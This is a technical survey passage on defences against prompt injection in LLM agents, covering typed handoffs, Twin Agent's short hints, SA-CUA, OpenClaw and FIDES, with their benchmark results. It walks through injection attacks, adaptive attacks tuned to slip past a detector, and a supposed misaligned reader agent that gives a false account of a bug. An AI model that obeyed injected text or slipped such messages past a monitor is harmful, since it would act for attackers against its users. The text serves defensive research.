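Willison's dual-LLM pattern lets the privileged model see only one kind of output from the quarantined model, a choice from a fixed set of categories. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases its entire defence, type-directed privilege separation, on this exception. The quarantined model can read anything, but it may hand over only numbers and choices from a list that the developer wrote. The privileged model sees these values and can choose its next step based on them, which CaMeL's fixed plans don't allow. The defence is less general than CaMeL, because a developer has to design a schema for each application, whereas CaMeL aims to handle whatever a user asks.

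### The four permitted types

Jacob and colleagues allow integers, floating-point numbers (which can have a decimal part), booleans (true or false) and fixed choices. They argue that none of these can carry an injected command. Numbers can't express an instruction, and a boolean is equivalent to a 0 or a 1. A fixed choice consists of words, but the developer wrote them, so an attacker can at most select one of the options. A handoff can combine several fields as long as each has one of these types.

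The handoff may not contain free text. If the application needs free text, the quarantined model stores it in an opaque variable, which the privileged model can use but not read, like $VAR2 in Willison's email example. The privileged side may send anything to the quarantined side. This is safe for integrity because the quarantined model can't act. A developer who cares about secrecy must still keep private data away from the quarantined model, since the text that model stores may end up in an email to a stranger.

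A permitted type does not make a field narrow by itself. An integer without a range has unlimited capacity, because a program can write any text as one very long number. A range of 0 to 10 prevents this, whether or not a language model would decode such a number and obey it. Lists raise the same problem. Under the May 2026 revision of the paper, a field can be a list of the permitted types, but its maximum length should be small to guard against encoded messages that the receiving model might decode.

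Jacob and colleagues built each of three agents twice, once in the usual way and once with typed handoffs. The revision replaced the results for the bug-fixing agent, so the table gives both the original and the revised results.

| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, typed | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
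| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

### The shopping agent

A user asks the shopping agent for an item with certain features and a maximum price. The agent searches a shop, opens product pages and buys what matches. The customer reviews on those pages are dangerous because anyone can write them. In the typed version, the quarantined agent reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is to the product. The privileged agent uses the median of each score. It also receives the number of reviews, so it can tell when the medians are based on only a few.

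Two scores with 11 possible values each allow 121 combinations, so a review can carry at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits. Twenty reviews passed on one by one could carry 138 bits. If the privileged model receives only the two medians, the total stops growing with the number of reviews. With an odd number of reviews, each median has 11 possible values, so the pair carries at most 6.9 bits for the whole product. An even number allows half points, which raises the count to 21 values per median and the limit to 8.8 bits. Jacob and colleagues say the privileged agent collects the scores and computes the medians, so these lower limits apply only if ordinary code computes the medians instead and the model never receives the individual scores.

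The median also limits how much one false score can change the result. Suppose five honest reviews give a product 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 for support. The median is 8 and the mean is 8.2. If an attacker changes one of the nines to a zero, the mean drops to 6.4 but the median stays at 8. Changing both nines to zeros lowers the median only to 7. A third zero gives the attacker a majority of the scores, and the median falls to 0. Jacob and colleagues therefore assume that most of a product's reviews are free of injections, which is reasonable for a popular product but less so for one with two reviews.

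This protection depends on the quarantined agent reading each review in a separate call. If it read all the reviews together, an injection in one could control the scores of all the others, and taking the median would not help.

The experiment used WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products and 500 test requests. The agent attempted each request five times and had to succeed in three to pass. The typed agent passed 112 requests and the undefended one 109, so the typed handoff did not measurably reduce performance. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some, but the shop's score still depends on whether the agent buys an item with the requested attributes and price. An agent that ignored reviews would probably have done about as well, so the result is weak evidence of how much useful information survives the reduction to two numbers.

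### The calendar agent

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Its quarantined agent reads the thread and lists the times the other person has suggested, using only one-hour slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. in a one-week calendar. It puts the topic, the video link and similar details into an opaque variable. The privileged agent can read the user's calendar but not the emails, and it either accepts a time or proposes others. A third agent writes the reply from the user's original request and the proposed times, without seeing the calendar.

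Nine slots on each of seven days make 63 options, so each list item carries at most log₂ 63, or just under 6 bits. The number of items matters more, because Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined agent decide how many slots to list and state no maximum. This leaves the message's capacity unlimited and departs from their own advice about lists.

A maximum would be easy to add, since few people suggest more than a handful of time slots. A list of up to three slots, in any order and with repeats, has 254,080 possible forms, so it can carry about 18 bits. If software also sorts the list and removes duplicates, 41,728 forms remain, or about 15.3 bits. Even without a maximum, sorting and removing duplicates would limit the list to 63 bits, because each of the 63 slots would be either in the list or not.

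Jacob and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of people with 10 to 30 events each in the week. They hid a secret code in every event description. In the attacks, the other person asked for the user's whole calendar. The undefended agent emailed the code in 63 of 100 cases and the typed agent in none. Here the design protects secrecy as well as integrity, because the agents that read and write the emails don't have the calendar. The replies still reveal some times when the user is free, as any scheduling assistant's replies must, and the researchers did not count this as a leak.

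### The bug-fixing agent

The third agent repairs software. A stranger's bug report may contain an injection, so the quarantined agent reads the report, searches a read-only copy of the code and locates the fault. In the 2025 version, the handoff contained only a file's position in a sorted list of all the files and the line numbers to examine. An ordinary program checked it against the schema. The privileged agent then wrote and tested a repair without seeing the report. Because the quarantined agent works on its own copy of the code, it can't bypass the handoff by leaving a message in a file.

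That version lost 35 percentage points of utility. The 2026 version added fixed choices for the category of bug, its scope and the role of each marked region of code, along with a judge that returns only the number of a repair plan. This version lost 23 points, fixing 81 of 180 bugs compared with 123 for the undefended agent. It also used a newer model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the richer schema.

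Jacob and colleagues attribute the original loss to the nature of the bugs, which come from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real software projects. In these bug reports, the reporter's own words often explain what is wrong. Suppose a user reports that a function for splitting a bill should round the last share up, not down. The privileged agent can learn where to look from a file number and a line number, but not which way to round. The other two agents don't have this problem, because a meeting time is already a choice from a short list, and the shopping agent gets its requirements from the user rather than from the reviews.

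The loss occurs because the schema's author did not know in advance what each report would need to include, not because the handoff can carry too few bits. In a project with 1,000 files, the file number carries about 10 bits, and each line number in a 500-line file adds about 9. A handoff that marks ten lines can therefore carry roughly 100 bits, far more than the shopping agent's two medians, and the quarantined agent again chooses the length of the list.

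Even so, the typed handoff recovered much of the utility lost under strict isolation. Hu and colleagues, who include Jacob, used the same model on a different selection of 232 bugs from the benchmark and fixed none when nothing crossed the interface. They also say that typed handoffs often cause severe losses of utility and need workflows designed by hand. The original paper had already acknowledged that finding a suitable interface can be difficult.

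### What the guarantee covers

Jacob and colleagues call their method secure by design. The claim holds for injected commands if every number has a range, every list has a maximum length and every option comes from someone trustworthy. A shop that used sellers' product names as options would break the last condition, because sellers could then write the options.

The experiments add little to this argument, because their zero success rates mainly confirm that the software worked as designed. All three used fixed injection texts written to take over an agent that reads them directly. The bug-fixing attack counted as successful only if the agent created a particular unrelated file, and the handoff could not convey that request. Taken alone, zero successes in 100 calendar attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

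Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover values that are valid but misleading. Their example is a trading program that follows social media, which an adversary could mislead by flooding social media with negative posts about a stock. They consider this arguably distinct from prompt injection, and the attack requires no injection. The distinction is less clear for the calendar and bug-fixing agents, because one quarantined agent reads the whole email thread or bug report, and an injection there could set every field of the handoff to any value the schema allows. The shopping test would have counted a purchase diverted by false scores, but the injection it used was an instruction to leave the page, not a request for a low score.

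*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a web page behind labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about any placeholder, specifying whether the answer should be a boolean, an integer, a decimal number, a date or a fixed choice. Developers don't have to foresee the questions, which removes much of the design work that Jacob's method requires. But the total capacity is harder to state in advance, because it grows with every question the agent asks.

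The freedom to choose questions seems to help. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, the masked agents did about as well as undefended ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, they solved most tasks but failed those that needed free text, such as describing the new feature an issue requests. Bug fixing poses the same difficulty. Nikolić and colleagues restored the lost utility by letting the agent request free text in such cases if the user approves it first.

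Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the quarantined model return any answer of the requested type. Such an attacker can't insert a command, but can corrupt a choice. For example, an agent looking for the one critical issue in a list may ask the quarantined model about each issue in turn. A false "yes" about the attacker's issue would make the agent act on the wrong one. They suggest asking about every issue and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. This catches the attack only if the agent also gets a "yes" about the right issue.

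### Checking a value before trusting it

Seip, Markovinović and Hein describe SA-CUA, a system that operates a computer through its screen, in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (October 2026). SA-CUA hides everything except the parts its rules mark as trustworthy, such as menus and buttons. When the privileged model needs a hidden value, the quarantined model reads it and must return it as one of a fixed set of types. Seip, Markovinović and Hein argue that limiting the type isn't enough, since even one bit can steer an agent onto the path an attacker wants.

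SA-CUA allows more types than Jacob does. They include whole and decimal numbers, dates, version numbers and screen positions, but also package names, usernames, email addresses, web addresses and file paths. The privileged model can also offer a list of options to choose from. Free text is forbidden, and so are booleans, because there is hardly any way to verify a bare "yes". A web address can carry far more information than a score from 0 to 10, so the type restrictions alone would leave a fairly wide interface. SA-CUA therefore gives the privileged model only a name for the value, as in the dual-LLM pattern. The model can include the hidden value in its answer to the user, but can't read it or use it in a consequential action until the value has passed a check.

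Passing the check is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted. A component that has not seen the value first works out from trusted sources what it should be. Ordinary code then compares the two, without asking a model for its opinion. The text on the screen therefore can't argue for its own acceptance. The evidence depends on the value:

| Value the agent needs | Trusted evidence |
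|---|---|
| A setting that the user typed | The user's instruction |
| A Python package described by what it does | What the model already knows, or a short list of candidates |
| A package for the Ubuntu operating system | The Ubuntu archive, to which only trusted maintainers can add names |
| A version of the program Node.js | The official list of releases |
| A code repository described by what it does | A new search on GitHub |
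| A colleague's email address | The user's contact book |

In one test, the user asked for a plugin mentioned in a Reddit thread, but the address in the thread contained a misspelled account name. The first check failed because the model had a different address in its training knowledge. A GitHub search then confirmed the model's address, and the agent installed the genuine plugin. Shell commands get stricter treatment. Software splits each command into parts, checks them and rebuilds the command from the approved parts, much as a cross-domain guard rebuilds a message. It refuses anything it can't analyse.

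An attacker can still make a check fail, and the privileged model will detect the failure. If the model has listed five acceptable packages, the attacker can choose among six outcomes (one of the five packages or a failure), which is about 2.6 bits by the capacity formula. Unlike with an ordinary fixed-choice field, the model has already selected all five packages as suitable for the task.

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 185 tasks with injections, using two privileged models. None of the attacks succeeded against it. In 78 of the tasks, the attacker replaced a value with another of the same type, such as a colleague's address with a lookalike. Attacks succeeded against an undefended agent on 43.6% of these 78 tasks with one model and 38.5% with the other. SA-CUA completed 50.9% and 69.2% of the 78 tasks with the two models, while the undefended agent completed 53.4% and 60.3%.

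The researchers also ran a version without endorsement, in which the privileged model received every typed answer unchecked. They also turned off the rule against clicking on hidden areas. Attacks then succeeded on 3.8% of the value-replacement tasks and 1.5% of another set, about four tasks in all. Hiding the screen and restricting the types had evidently stopped most of the attacks. Endorsement dealt with the few that remained, which a schema can't stop.

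Without injections, SA-CUA completed about half of 99 website tasks taken from Nikolić and colleagues, while the undefended agent completed over 90%. The cautious rules hid more than half of the trustworthy elements on web pages, so the agent often couldn't find the button it needed. Endorsement was probably not the main reason for the lower completion rate, since the version without it did slightly worse. Successful runs used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent's and cost about 4.2 times as much when the provider reused repeated text.

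SA-CUA can't endorse some values. One task asked the agent to send $100 to a shop whose account number appeared only on an untrusted page. SA-CUA failed because it had nothing to compare the number with, whereas the undefended agent made the payment. The system also relies on the sources it checks against. Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as an authority, even though anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. The system protects only integrity, so an agent could still disclose private information in a public post.

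The check compares a value with independent evidence, so it rejects a false address whether the quarantined model is compromised or misaligned. SA-CUA still has to trust the privileged model, because that model chooses the evidence and can supply the list of acceptable values.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, describes another computer-use system. This one controls how the agent uses a value instead of checking whether the value is right. Before each action, the privileged model writes a short program that fixes which questions the quarantined model will answer and what the answers may affect. If the user wants a customer's review copied into a product description, the review can supply the text but can't change which field the agent types it into. Because the privileged model writes a new program each time, it can adapt to what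 has happened on the screen. On 400 web tasks, the system succeeded 53.55% of the time, against 55.12% for an undefended agent. Choudhary and colleagues ran these tests without attacks. They support their security claim with a proof that assumes the software has correctly separated trusted from untrusted content.

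## Interfaces that still carry short free text

Typed handoffs lose the most utility when the sender's own words matter, as they do in bug reports. Some designers therefore keep a text field in the handoff and try to make it safe with measures such as a filter or a length limit. Unlike a number or a fixed choice, a 100-character field can hold many different commands, so the system is safe only if something detects them or the privileged model ignores them.

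### The OpenClaw experiment

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) splits an email assistant into two agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. A reader agent opens the emails and can otherwise only store a summary of them as a JSON message. An actor agent receives this message and can send email. The message has fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items, but the schema hardly limits what these fields contain.

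*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the public contest that produced the attacks. Its 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. One successful email reads like a friendly reminder to send somebody a confirmation. Such an email is a problem for the OpenClaw schema, because even an honest reader might list the request as an action item.

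Cheng and Tsao replayed 22,899 distinct attacks from the contest's first phase against a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. Of these, 649 succeeded, or 2.83%. They then tried those 649 attacks on three other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who reads the email | Who can send email | Form of the summary | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One agent | The same agent | None required | 649 (100%, by selection) |
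| JSON only | One agent | The same agent | JSON | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents only | The reader | The actor | Free-form text | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents and JSON | The reader | The actor | JSON | 0 |

The JSON-only result is weak evidence about narrow interfaces because a single agent read the email, wrote the summary and kept its email tool. The injected text had therefore already reached the component that could act. Attacks succeeded most often when the attacker wanted a budget figure from another email, with 49 of 173 succeeding.

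The last two rows compare JSON handoffs with prose handoffs, and they differ by two attacks. If both arrangements were equally safe, two failures would both land in the same arrangement half the time by chance. The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence that the JSON format helped once the agents were separate.

Separating the agents made a much larger difference, though the baseline probably exaggerates it. Language models don't always respond to the same text in the same way, and the 649 attacks were chosen because they had worked once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The organisers took a sample of the attacks that had succeeded on Claude and GPT models and reran them on the same models. At least half worked again, but many failed. Some of the 649 would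 probably have failed on a second attempt against the single agent too, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 649 successes to two.

### Injected content in the summaries

Cheng and Tsao also ran a simple program that searched each JSON summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. It flagged injected content in 63.7% of the summaries, or about 413. The count is rough because an address in a summary may be harmless, and a politely reworded request would match none of the patterns.

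The program only logged what it found and let every summary through, so the actor received several hundred summaries with suspicious content. It acted on none of them. Cheng and Tsao attribute this to the JSON format, which they think removes the persuasive framing that makes an injection work. But the two-agent setup without JSON stopped all but two attacks, so rewriting by the reader or the actor model's own caution may explain most of the result.

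Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as structural and independent of how any model behaves. This is true of the reader, which can't send an email whatever it has read, but not of the actor, which has the email tool and reads text that an attacker has influenced. They acknowledge in their limitations that the defence would weaken if attackers could put instructions the actor follows into the JSON fields.

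*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents and found that they could not reliably distinguish injected instructions from genuine messages. Signing the messages reduced the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Signatures can help detect messages from an impostor, but messages from a compromised reader would still carry valid signatures.

The contest's participants wrote the 649 attacks for assistants built on Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini, with the contest's own defences in place, and designed none of them for the two-agent system. Among teams that eventually beat a defence in the first phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted an average of 89 failed submissions before the first success against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. Replaying the old attacks doesn't test what attackers could achieve through similar trial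 and error against the two-agent system.

The baseline also depends heavily on the setup. In OpenClaw, 2.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5 mini, but 47% succeeded when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest in their own assistant. The two teams may have used different selections of attacks, so the figures don't directly compare the assistants. They do show that a model's resistance in one system doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. Cheng and Tsao report no utility figures, so their experiment can't show how much the separation impaired ordinary work.

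### Strict formats with an exception for long text

Another approach uses narrow fields where possible and makes an exception for tasks that need a whole passage. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), the agent states which data it expects, in what format and within what limits, before it calls a tool. For example, a date must have the form YYYY-MM-DD, and an age must lie between 0 and 120. A language model then extracts only those items from the tool's result. This discards much of the material in which attackers hide instructions, such as the comments field in a contact record when the agent needs only an email address. However, the formats are part of a prompt and software does not enforce them as it would a schema, so the protection depends on the extracting model following them.

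Summarising an email requires its text, so a structured format cannot exclude it. For tasks like this, Yu and colleagues first show the text to a model and check whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, they treat the text as suspicious and ask the model to delete the passages that prompted the call.

On AgentDojo, the strongest of three stock attacks succeeded 26.45% of the time against an undefended agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b. Extraction alone reduced this to 4.53%, and adding the check on text reduced it to 0.53%. Utility without attacks fell from 61.9% to 48.5%. With Qwen3-32B, which reasons at greater length, utility fell from 83.5% to 45.4%. Yu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning made the check worse, because the model more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted information the task needed.

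The check tests only for unauthorised tool calls, so it misses a false value in a call the user requested, such as an attacker's email address in place of a doctor's.

### How Twin Agent works

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues published Twin Agent, a design that accepts free text but keeps it short. Its Explore Agent serves as the quarantined model and its Safe Agent as the privileged one. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters.

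The design borrows from video compression, which saves space by storing only what has changed since the previous frame. The Explore Agent receives everything the Safe Agent receives, plus the untrusted material, so it only has to supply what the Safe Agent lacks for its next action rather than summarise a whole bug report. It can send nothing if the Safe Agent already has enough information.

In the software repair version, both agents see the code and the results of every command, but only the Explore Agent sees the bug report. A step proceeds as follows:

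1. The Explore Agent reads the report and the Safe Agent's work so far, and decides which command it would run next. The system doesn't execute this command.
2. If the Safe Agent would need a fact from the report to choose the same command, the Explore Agent writes a hint.
3. Software cuts or blocks a hint that exceeds the limit.
4. A detector, which is a language model with a short prompt, classifies the hint as suspicious or not. The system withholds suspicious hints.
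5. The Safe Agent reads any remaining hint, along with a standing reminder that hints are untrusted background information, and runs one command.

In the bill-splitting example, a hint that the function should round the last share up can fit in about 50 characters. The Safe Agent can then check the function to see whether the report makes sense.

The same arrangement works for assistants that use office tools, where the untrusted material is whatever the tools return. The Safe Agent acts on the user's request and the hints, and unlike CaMeL, it can choose its next step after the Explore Agent has read the data. Developers also don't have to write a schema for each application, which typed handoffs require.

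### Results on three benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested the design on 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, on AgentDojo, and on 60 tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, a platform for attacking agents in simulated workplaces. The 60 tasks involved finance and customer records, the areas where injections worked most often.

| Benchmark | Model | Hint limit | Utility, undefended | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
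|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite with injections | GPT-5.2 | 100 characters | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 characters | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 100 characters | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 characters | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

The most impressive result is in software repair, where the agent with short hints fixed 145 bugs, three more than the undefended agent. Strict isolation had fixed none of those bugs, and typed handoffs had lowered performance by 23 percentage points on a different selection.

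Twin Agent's results on AgentDojo varied by type of task. It did better than the undefended agent on travel and banking tasks, but utility on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% (19 tasks) to 66.7% (14 tasks). In the same comparison, CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as either agent but stopped every attack.

The 3.3% on DecodingTrust-Agent is two successful attacks out of 60. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but the attacks were ready-made and not adapted to Twin Agent's design. A 100-character limit and a detector therefore don't reliably stop even attacks written for other systems.

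### The capacity of a hint

A 100-character hint can carry about 657 bits, and a 200-character hint about 1,314. The remarks field in the cross-domain guard example can also carry about 657 bits, while the shopping agent's two median scores can carry only 6.9.

The Explore Agent can also send a new hint at every step, so it could send 2,000 characters over 20 steps. The limit on each hint caps the total for a run only if the developer also caps the number of hints. The agent's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat or rephrase earlier hints, but a compromised agent could ignore it.

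An honest hint in English uses only a small part of this capacity. The limit leaves much more room than a short command needs, so it can't stop one from crossing the interface. Hu and colleagues instead rely on the observation that successful injections against the strongest current models tend to be long. They want a limit that leaves room for useful facts but not for text that would override the Safe Agent's task.

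### When the reader is fully compromised

Hu and colleagues tested this assumption by attacking the software repair version with knowledge of its design. They pursued two harmful goals unrelated to the bug, adding a code to a file and deleting a file.

An attacking model wrote candidate hints and revised them over up to 100 rounds. It was given the detector's instructions and told after each round whether the hint had worked. When the 20 best hints were tested on the Safe Agent alone, none made it take the harmful action in its next step. In another test, text in a bug report made the Explore Agent forward a chosen hint every time. The Explore Agent was in effect fully compromised, the situation a narrow interface is supposed to contain.

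They then combined the two parts in complete repair runs. In 57 of 232 runs, at least one malicious hint got past the detector. The Safe Agent usually checked the hint against the code and went on to look for the real bug, but in 11 runs it eventually took the harmful action. The attack therefore succeeded in 4.7% of all runs and 19% of the runs in which a malicious hint got through. Measuring only the next step would have given a success rate of zero.

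Hu and colleagues reran the 11 failed cases five times each, and the harmful action didn't occur in any of the 55 reruns. They conclude that the failures were random. This seems right in that those 11 bug reports were not unusually dangerous. But the reruns don't show that the risk is lower than 4.7%, because a system that fails at that rate would complete 55 runs without a failure about 7% of the time.

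Random failures also help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each malicious report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is about 62%. Hu and colleagues suggest running each task several times and taking a vote. With three runs and independent failures, a majority would be harmful only about 0.7% of the time. But Twin Agent already costs about twice as much as the undefended agent at this hint limit, so three runs would cost about six times as much.

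The test may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve. The attacking model optimised its hints for a single step because optimising them over whole runs would have taken too many resources. The goals were also easy to recognise as out of place in a bug repair. A misaligned Explore Agent that gave a plausible but false account of the bug would be harder to detect, since the detector looks for suspicious instructions and the hint would contain none.

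### Longer and shorter hints

Hu and colleagues tested limits from 50 to 200 characters, as well as hints of any length. Longer hints improved utility because they gave the Safe Agent more information about the bug, but they also raised the attack success rate in the single-step test, where the researchers assumed that the attacker controlled the whole hint. The reminder and the detector each reduced the risk, and using both gave the best balance.

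This supports the idea that a designer can trade utility against risk by changing one number. The exact shape of the trade-off is less certain because the samples were small. The utility test used only 20 bugs, so one bug changes the result by five percentage points. Each setting had ten attack attempts, so one success changes the attack's success rate by ten percentage points.

The experiment also doesn't establish a safe length for text hints. That length depends on the shortest injection that works, which can change when someone finds a better attack or the developer installs a different model.

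### Dependence on the model and the detector

Newer models are much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections its model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in one generation, cutting the failure rate about 18-fold. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A Safe Agent built on one of these models might resist hints that occasionally worked on GPT-5.2.

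A newer model is not always a safer receiver, though. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini obeyed an injected instruction in 96% of trials, almost as often as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often.

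Replacing the Safe Agent's model with a cheaper one could therefore undo much of the protection without any change to the interface. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on techniques from their contest. Ten worked against GPT-5.2, the model in the Twin Agent repair tests, but 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini. A test result applies to one configuration, as does the approval of a cross-domain guard, so the developer would have to repeat the adaptive test after changing the model or the detector.

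A single attack could also work against many systems. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time.

The detector has similar weaknesses. Abdelnabi and colleagues reran their detectors on attacks that had triggered the email tool. The language-model judge caught 99.4% of these attacks from the contest's first phase and 96.5% from the second. Two versions of a commercial text classifier caught 60% and 68% from the first phase but 43% and 49% from the second, after the organisers had strengthened the defences and participants had adapted. Many of the emails looked like ordinary office messages, which often contain legitimate requests.

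Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no detector can fully solve prompt injection because whether a request is legitimate depends on its context, including who is asking and what the user wants. An attacker can always describe a context in which a forbidden action looks appropriate, and rules strict enough to block that action will also block some genuine requests. A 100-character hint leaves less room for a misleading context, but it also gives the detector less evidence for judging whether the context is real.

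In all of these tests, an outsider has to persuade or deceive the Safe Agent. Twin Agent runs both agents on the same model, so if that model were misaligned, the Safe Agent might cooperate without being persuaded or deceived.

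## Information-flow labels that limit untrusted values: FIDES and LLMbda

Information-flow control relies only on where a text came from, whereas a detector like Twin Agent's has to judge from the text itself whether it is an attack. Software labels every piece of data, combines the labels whenever data is combined, and checks them before each action. CaMeL's tags work this way. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can also record in the label how much information a value can carry, so a policy can treat an untrusted yes or no differently from an untrusted paragraph.

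### Labels for trust and secrecy

The simplest labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. *SPA* (2026) traces the secrecy part to the Bell–LaPadula rule and the trust part to Biba's counterpart, under which less trustworthy data must not influence actions that need more trustworthy input. A value made from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and secret if any source is secret.

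| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | The user's request | A file in the user's private code repository |
| **Untrusted** | A stranger's bug report | Anything based on both the report and the private file |

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack that ends in the bottom right cell. A stranger files a report in a public repository, asking for information from a private one to be added as a comment. A coding assistant with access to both reads the report, which makes its context untrusted, and then the private file, which makes the context secret as well. A policy forbids the assistant from posting publicly in that state. The assistant can still work unsupervised on tasks that involve only public or only private repositories.

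FIDES uses two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. The second allows data to go only to people who are permitted to read it. The second policy alone would not stop a prompt injection, but it would limit the damage by preventing the attacker from sending data to anyone else.

Software can't easily tell which parts of its input a language model used, so after the model reads a single untrusted email, everything it writes must be labelled untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted values with names, as the dual-LLM pattern does, but only if showing the values would make the context's label stricter. The privileged model might see an email's trusted fields but only a name in place of its body.

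### Recording the type of a value

When the privileged model needs to know something about a hidden value, it queries the quarantined model and specifies the type of the answer. In the design, constrained decoding enforces that type, and the label records it. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a boolean, to a choice from a short list, to free text. A policy can then allow an "untrusted boolean" to influence a consequential action while blocking an "untrusted string", because the boolean limits the untrusted source's influence to one bit.

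The one-bit limit applies to each answer, not to the whole run. Combining two labels keeps the larger type, so two booleans combine into "boolean". A context with ten untrusted booleans would have the same label as a context with one, although the ten can carry up to 10 bits. To limit the total, a developer would have to count the answers separately.

The meeting request from the mailbox example shows how the parts fit together:

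1. The privileged model orders the top three emails. FIDES stores them under a name and labels them untrusted, and the model's context stays trusted.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and specifies a boolean. FIDES stores the answer as an untrusted boolean.
3. The privileged model opens the answer and reads "true". Its context now contains untrusted data, but only a boolean.
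4. The privileged model asks for the event's details. FIDES stores them under another name, and the model does not open them.
5. The privileged model orders a calendar entry that uses the stored details. FIDES checks the labels, inserts the details and creates the event.

A strict policy would block step 5, because the decision to create the event depends on the untrusted answer from step 3. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy here because a boolean alone is unlikely to produce an injection. The relaxed policy must also accept untrusted event details, since they appear only in the email.

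They also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A choice among these three carries at most 1.58 bits, but one option forwards email, so allowing the choice is only as safe as the most harmful option on the list.

### What the AgentDojo results cover

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo still counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. In some of the cases they discounted, AgentDojo had counted a tool call that the policy blocked. In others, the policy deliberately allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message that had no links and contained only information its readers were entitled to know.

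AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers based theirs on the benchmark's attacks, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. The zero therefore shows that the checks work when every dangerous source is labeled correctly, which developers may not manage. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's data as trusted and public.

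The checks cost a good deal of utility. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without attacks:

| Suite | Model | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
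| Office work | o1 | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | o1 | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | o1 | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
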